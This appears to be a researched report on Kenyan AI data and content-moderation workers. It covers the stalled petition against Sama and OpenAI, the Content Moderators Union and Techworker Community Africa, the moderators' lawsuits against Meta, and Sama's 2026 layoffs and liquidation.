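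In July 2026 the Bill was at its second reading in the National Assembly, with debate due to resume on the 28th, according to *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* (Kipruto, 2026). It still needed the Assembly's approval and the president's signature. Frida Mwangi, who chairs the Kenya Union of Gig Workers, told a radio interviewer that it was "a good bill" overall but neglected people who work for outsourcing firms. Wycliffe Alutalala of the Africa Tech Workers Movement wanted clause 10 to treat people hired online as employees. As introduced, it covers people who work for wages or a salary, so it may well leave out an Uber driver whom the company regards as self-employed.

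### What became of the petition

The 2023 petition seems to have stalled before any committee examined it. The National Assembly of Kenya's *Petitions Tracker 2026* (2026) lists 118 petitions as of 20 August 2026, and none concerns Sama, OpenAI or outsourced technology work.

The list includes only petitions that a member or the Speaker has presented to the House, so one that reached parliament's offices and went no further would not appear. Numbers 37, 38, 39 and 42 of 2023 are missing, and the petitions with nearby numbers reached the House between late June and mid-August, around the time the four filed. One of the missing numbers could be theirs, but 29 of the numbers from 1 to 82 are missing for that year, so these gaps are weak evidence. Mzalendo's *Public Petitions* counts 147 petitions in the current parliament, perhaps because it includes some that nobody has presented.

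Delay is a less likely explanation, because committees have since reported on all 17 petitions that the tracker shows reaching the House between mid-June and late August 2023. If a member had presented the workers' petition that summer, the Public Petitions Committee would probably have finished with it by now. The tracker does not cover the Senate or inquiries that a committee opens without a petition, so someone in parliament may still have taken up the subject another way.

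Parliament was willing to consider petitions about technology. In August 2023, about five weeks after the four filed, the Speaker presented a petition from Bob Ndolo, the head of a consultancy, to ban TikTok in Kenya. The committee reported in September 2024, and the House adopted its report in February 2026. Parliament moved faster on a petition for legal recognition and protection from an association of motorcycle riders who find work through apps. The House received it in September 2024 and adopted the transport committee's report in April 2025.

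The committee's work also included complaints by former employees against a private company. In 2025, it reported on a petition from people who said that a flower company in Nakuru had unfairly dismissed them. A report only makes recommendations, and adopting one does not change the law. But for all three groups, a committee considered their complaint and wrote down its conclusions.

It is unclear why the Sama workers did not. Members may have been reluctant to sponsor an inquiry into outsourcing because of the government's hopes for it, or there may have been a mistake in the paperwork. Mathenge spoke to Wangari in May 2024, ten months after the filing, and her article still described the inquiry as something the petitioners wanted and mentioned no hearing.

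## The union, Techworker Community Africa and their influence

Okinyi was organising workers before he petitioned parliament. On 1 May 2023, two months before the petition, more than 150 people who worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT met in Nairobi and voted to form the Content Moderators Union. *Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT content moderators in Kenya finally unionise* (Musau, 2023) gives that number, but Nation's *Facebook, Youtube and TikTok content moderators in Kenya form labour union* puts the attendance at 200. The union planned to accept moderators from any major technology company (Africa Solutions Media Hub, 2023).

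TIME credits Okinyi with helping to start the union. By September 2024 he was its chairperson, and it had more than 400 members at several companies. Others helped run it too. In *Checking on the Progress of Content Moderators in Africa* (Hendrix, 2023), an interview with several moderators, Mathenge calls himself the union's "current admin" and James Oyange, a former TikTok moderator, says he works as an organiser. Membership grew while Okinyi was involved, but it is hard to say how much of the growth was due to him.

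Sama's Facebook moderators had already tried to organise in 2019, when Daniel Motaung and more than 100 colleagues in Nairobi started a group called the Alliance. Sama dismissed Motaung and told him in his dismissal letter that his actions had put its relationship with Facebook at great risk, according to Vota (2026), in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*. Sama says it fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues. Even if he did, the letter shows that Sama feared losing its client, which gave it a motive to discourage a union.

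Mathenge gives a similar account of the OpenAI project. He told Hendrix that he asked Sama's management to help his team get counselling, received no commitment, and then went to a director's office to warn that the team might take matters into its own hands. He says managers thought him arrogant and that Sama ended his contract. This is only his side, but if it is accurate, managers knew the team was in distress, which is hard to reconcile with Sama's later statement that claims of mental health problems had not come to its attention.

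The main practical argument for a union is that a team leader who complains alone is easy to replace. A collective agreement can also settle in advance what a worker may do when something goes wrong. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes a Facebook moderator at Sama who recognised friends from home among the victims in a video of a massacre in Ethiopia. He asked his supervisor for a five-minute break, which an agreement could have guaranteed him, and she refused.

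### Registration and bargaining

The vote was only the first formal step towards a registered union. Sixteen months later, Okinyi was still trying to complete the registration. TIME attributes the delay to Kenya's slow bureaucracy, but Oyange told Nonprofit Quarterly that people were trying to stop the union. He also said a company had turned him down for a job because his name was all over the internet as an advocate for workers' rights.

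It is unclear whether the union has since registered. In June 2026, AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* described moderators as "beginning to establish" it. That suggests the union had not yet registered, although the phrase could also describe one that had registered recently.

Registration alone would not force a company to negotiate. Under Kenya's Labour Relations Act, an employer must recognise a union for collective bargaining if it represents a simple majority of the employees eligible to join. Sama had at least 1,108 employees in Nairobi in early 2026. The union's 400 members were spread over several companies, and even if all of them had worked at Sama, they would probably have fallen short of a majority. The union might reach a majority more easily at a small employer, or find one willing to negotiate without a majority. There is no sign so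 far that it has signed a collective agreement.

High turnover also makes it difficult to build a majority. The legal test counts current employees, but Okinyi, Mathenge and Oyange had all left the jobs that made them activists. Workers told AlgorithmWatch about being "on the bench", suspended without pay but still on call, sometimes for months. Many Facebook moderators had also come to Kenya from other African countries. Sonia Kgomo, who moderated Facebook for Sama, told Hendrix that after the layoffs most of her group no longer had valid immigration status and could not afford to fly home. Such a worker takes a much bigger risk by joining a union than a Kenyan who can go back to their family.

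### Techworker Community Africa

According to TIME, Okinyi's other organisation, Techworker Community Africa (TCA), trains students and Africans who work in AI in labour rights, steers them away from insecure short-term jobs, and campaigns for higher pay and better psychological care. It does not need the support of a majority of workers at any company to do this. "The biggest problem is that workers are not informed of their rights," Okinyi told the magazine.

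That is plausible for some of the complaints about Sama, since someone who knows the law is better placed to question a vague contract or claim unpaid wages. But Mathenge knew what his team needed and asked for it, and he says he lost his job as a result. Training probably helps most where workers can also enforce the rights they have learned about, for example through a union or a court.

TIME reported that Okinyi founded Techworker Community Africa in 2024 with his "meager savings", and Sundance Collab calls him its founder and chief executive. The organization's website lists five founders: Okinyi, Mathenge, Kings Korodi, Ogallo Albert and Terry Mghoi. Both versions could be true if Okinyi supplied the money and the others helped to set it up. The website's version is safer because a magazine profile of one person tends to leave out colleagues.

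The site also says that the founders formed the non-governmental organisation, a for-profit technology and data agency, and a "worker-supporting DAO". A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group whose members usually make decisions by voting through blockchain software. The site does not explain what this one does.

If TCA's agency won contracts and paid its labellers well, it would be evidence that a company can do this work on better terms than Sama offered. The founders would also become employers, under the same pressure from clients to keep prices down, while advising workers on their rights. TCA's description of the agency lists no clients or pay rates, so it is unclear whether the agency has done any work.

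TCA's only known sources of money are Okinyi's savings and donations from the marketing firm Strong Brand Social. TCA's account of itself doesn't include a budget, the number of people trained, or an example of a contract or wage that improved because of its advice. The training may still be useful. A small organisation may not have the money to follow up with its trainees, and a worker who turned down a bad contract would not appear in any statistics.

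Okinyi continued to speak for the organisation in 2025, when ICTworks, a website about technology in international development, published an interview with him. He and Mathenge also appear in *Ghost in the Machine*, a documentary by Valerie Veatch, and joined her for a panel discussion that Sundance Collab offers online. These appearances show that TCA's founders were still campaigning, but not how much training TCA did in 2025 or 2026.

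TCA is easy to confuse with the Data Labelers Association, another Kenyan organisation with similar aims. The association's secretary general is Michael Geoffrey Asia, who used to annotate pornography for an AI company and then work a second shift posing as a sex chatbot. Koebler reported that the association wants better pay, benefits and mental health services, and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. It held a large event at the Nairobi Arboretum to sign up members. AlgorithmWatch lists the association and the Content Moderators Union as separate groups. There is no evidence of a formal link between the association and TCA, so Okinyi can't be credited with the association's recruitment.

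### The lawsuits against Meta

Facebook moderators brought the best-known legal cases about this work in Kenya. Motaung sued Meta and Sama in 2022 over conditions at the Nairobi moderation hub and the treatment of workers who tried to organise. In 2023, a group of moderators sued Meta, Sama and another outsourcing company, Majorel, after Sama stopped moderating Facebook content and made them redundant. Mwanaspoti's *Kenyan Facebook content moderators form union* gives the number of claimants as 43 and Nation gives 184, probably because more people joined after the first filing.

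The larger group is seeking $1.6 billion from Meta, according to Hellerstein. The moderators say they were unfairly dismissed and that a blacklist kept them from getting their old jobs back when Majorel took over the contract.

Meta first argued that a Kenyan court had no power over a foreign company. Njenga Kimani, a researcher at the Nairobi pro-democracy group Siasa Place, told Hendrix that the court rejected this because Meta had been operating in Kenya through Sama. The Court of Appeal agreed in September 2024 that moderators could sue Meta in Kenya. The ruling is important for outsourced workers, but it only decides where they can bring a claim. The moderators still have to prove that Meta was responsible for what happened to them.

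Winning court orders has not always helped the moderators either. A Nairobi judge suspended the layoffs in March 2023 until the case was over. Kgomo, one of the claimants, said in December that they had gone about eight months without the salaries the court had ordered. In August 2023 a judge told the two sides to settle, but the talks collapsed in October. Hellerstein reported that the moderators' lawyers accused Meta of ignoring their requests for compensation and mental health services.

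The dispute was still going on in November 2026. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, reported that The Oversight Lab was calling for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing. The larger group therefore seems unlikely to have collected damages from Meta. The progress of Motaung's own case is less clear. Muthoni, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, reported that thirty former moderators are also seeking 3.6 billion shillings. This may be a third case or an offshoot of the larger one.

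Okinyi is probably not a party to either of the two main cases. The claimants moderated Facebook, whereas he labelled text for OpenAI. When he petitioned parliament in July 2023, Nairobi News reported that the petitioners had not sued OpenAI or Sama. He might still benefit from a judgment against Meta, because data labellers could use the same reasoning against OpenAI. But OpenAI could reply that a few months of labelling is very different from years of moderating Facebook.

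### Sama's layoffs and closure

On 16 April 2026, Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 employees in Nairobi. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reported that Meta had ended a major contract and that Sama had tried and failed to keep it. In November, Sama told its creditors that it was winding down and selling its assets. Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026) reported that the company gave lawsuits as a reason.

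This seems to support President Ruto's warning that Kenya loses jobs because of lawsuits. Legal fees are expensive, and a client may well avoid a contractor that keeps appearing in the news. But Sama also had an incentive to blame the people suing it, and it had just lost a client whose contract supported a significant part of its Nairobi operations. Losing a client that important can make a company fail even if nobody sues it. Vota argues that Sama's backers in the development world had overlooked the risk of depending on Meta.

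Whether pressure from workers contributed to the loss of more than a thousand jobs depends on why Meta left. Sama's country head, Annepeace Alwala, told Capital FM only that client programmes "evolve". If Meta wanted to get away from the lawsuits, the pressure did contribute, but if it had finished the project or found a cheaper supplier, the jobs would have gone anyway.

The events of 2023 are better evidence on whether pressure drives work out of the country. Sama gave up Facebook moderation that year after bad publicity and a lawsuit, and the contract went to Majorel, which also had offices in Nairobi. So Kenya kept at least some of the work, though the moderators who had complained say they could not get it back. But moving a contract within one city is cheaper than moving it abroad, and Meta may not make the same choice every time. Knowing where Meta sent the work that Sama lost in 2026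 would help.

The worry deserves to be taken seriously because the lost jobs were valuable. Vota describes a randomised trial in which economists followed 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for Sama's training. Those who received the training and a referral to a job at Sama earned 37 per cent more a month than the comparison group, and their unemployment rate was 10 percentage points lower. Among women, the gain in earnings was 60 per cent. People who received only the training were no better off after two and a half years.

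That last result suggests that most of the benefit came from the job, not the skills, so it could end when the job does. The trial also found that people who had left Sama still earned more, but they were not a random group and had not all been looking for work in the same month. The earnings figures do not show whether a particular kind of work, such as reading about child abuse, was worth the harm it did.

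A recognised union could have negotiated over severance pay and the order of dismissals, though it might not have saved the jobs. Sama issued its notices under a section of the Employment Act that also requires employers to tell a union when they are making any of its members redundant. An unregistered union would find it harder to insist on being told.

### Okinyi's recognition and results

Okinyi's best-known honour is his place on TIME's 2024 list of the 100 most influential people in AI. Mathenge was on the 2023 list. Perrigo, who broke the story of the Sama project for TIME, also wrote Okinyi's profile, so the choice was not entirely independent of the earlier coverage. The magazine had good reason to think the subject important, but its list is an editorial judgement and does not measure what changed for workers.

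Techworker Community Africa's *Recent Highlights & Global Press* lists coverage from The Wall Street Journal, The Guardian, Al Jazeera, France 24 and TechCrunch, among others. The coverage is more about the Kenyan workers as a group than about Okinyi. One item is a podcast with Mathenge, and another is TIME's original investigation, which does not name Okinyi.

His influence on research and policy is harder to trace. Sundance Collab says that his work includes policy advocacy and "global research collaborations", but it does not name a study or a law. The clearest sign of political interest abroad came on 13 September 2023, when a group of American lawmakers led by Representative Pramila Jayapal and Senator Edward Markey wrote to nine AI companies, including OpenAI. They asked how the companies used data workers and what conditions those people worked in, and requested written answers by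 11 October.

The letter came two months after the petition in Nairobi. The announcement from Rep. Pramila Jayapal's office, *Rep. Jayapal, Sen. Markey Lead Colleagues in Demanding Answers from AI Companies* (2023), mentions neither Kenya nor Okinyi, though the lawmakers behind the letter may well have read about the Kenyan workers. Its main example of low wages is Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, where it puts median pay at $1.77 an hour. The letter asked for information and did not itself change any company's obligations.

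Some of the biggest changes at Sama happened too early for Okinyi's public campaign to have caused them. Sama stopped labelling text for OpenAI in March 2022, ten months before TIME published its investigation. In January 2023, four months before the vote to form the union, it announced that it was leaving content moderation. OpenAI sent a conciliatory reply to the petition but did not promise higher pay or compensation. The Business Laws Bill, as introduced in parliament, contained no rules on harmful content.

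Working conditions across the industry also show little sign of improvement. In 2026, workers told AlgorithmWatch that software counted how many tasks they completed each hour and that they could lose a bonus or a shift if the count dropped slightly, even when the material was disturbing. These workers may be unhappier than most, because AlgorithmWatch found them through direct contact and workers' groups on Telegram and WhatsApp. Still, their complaints closely resemble what Sama's staff said about the pressure to work fast on the OpenAI project.
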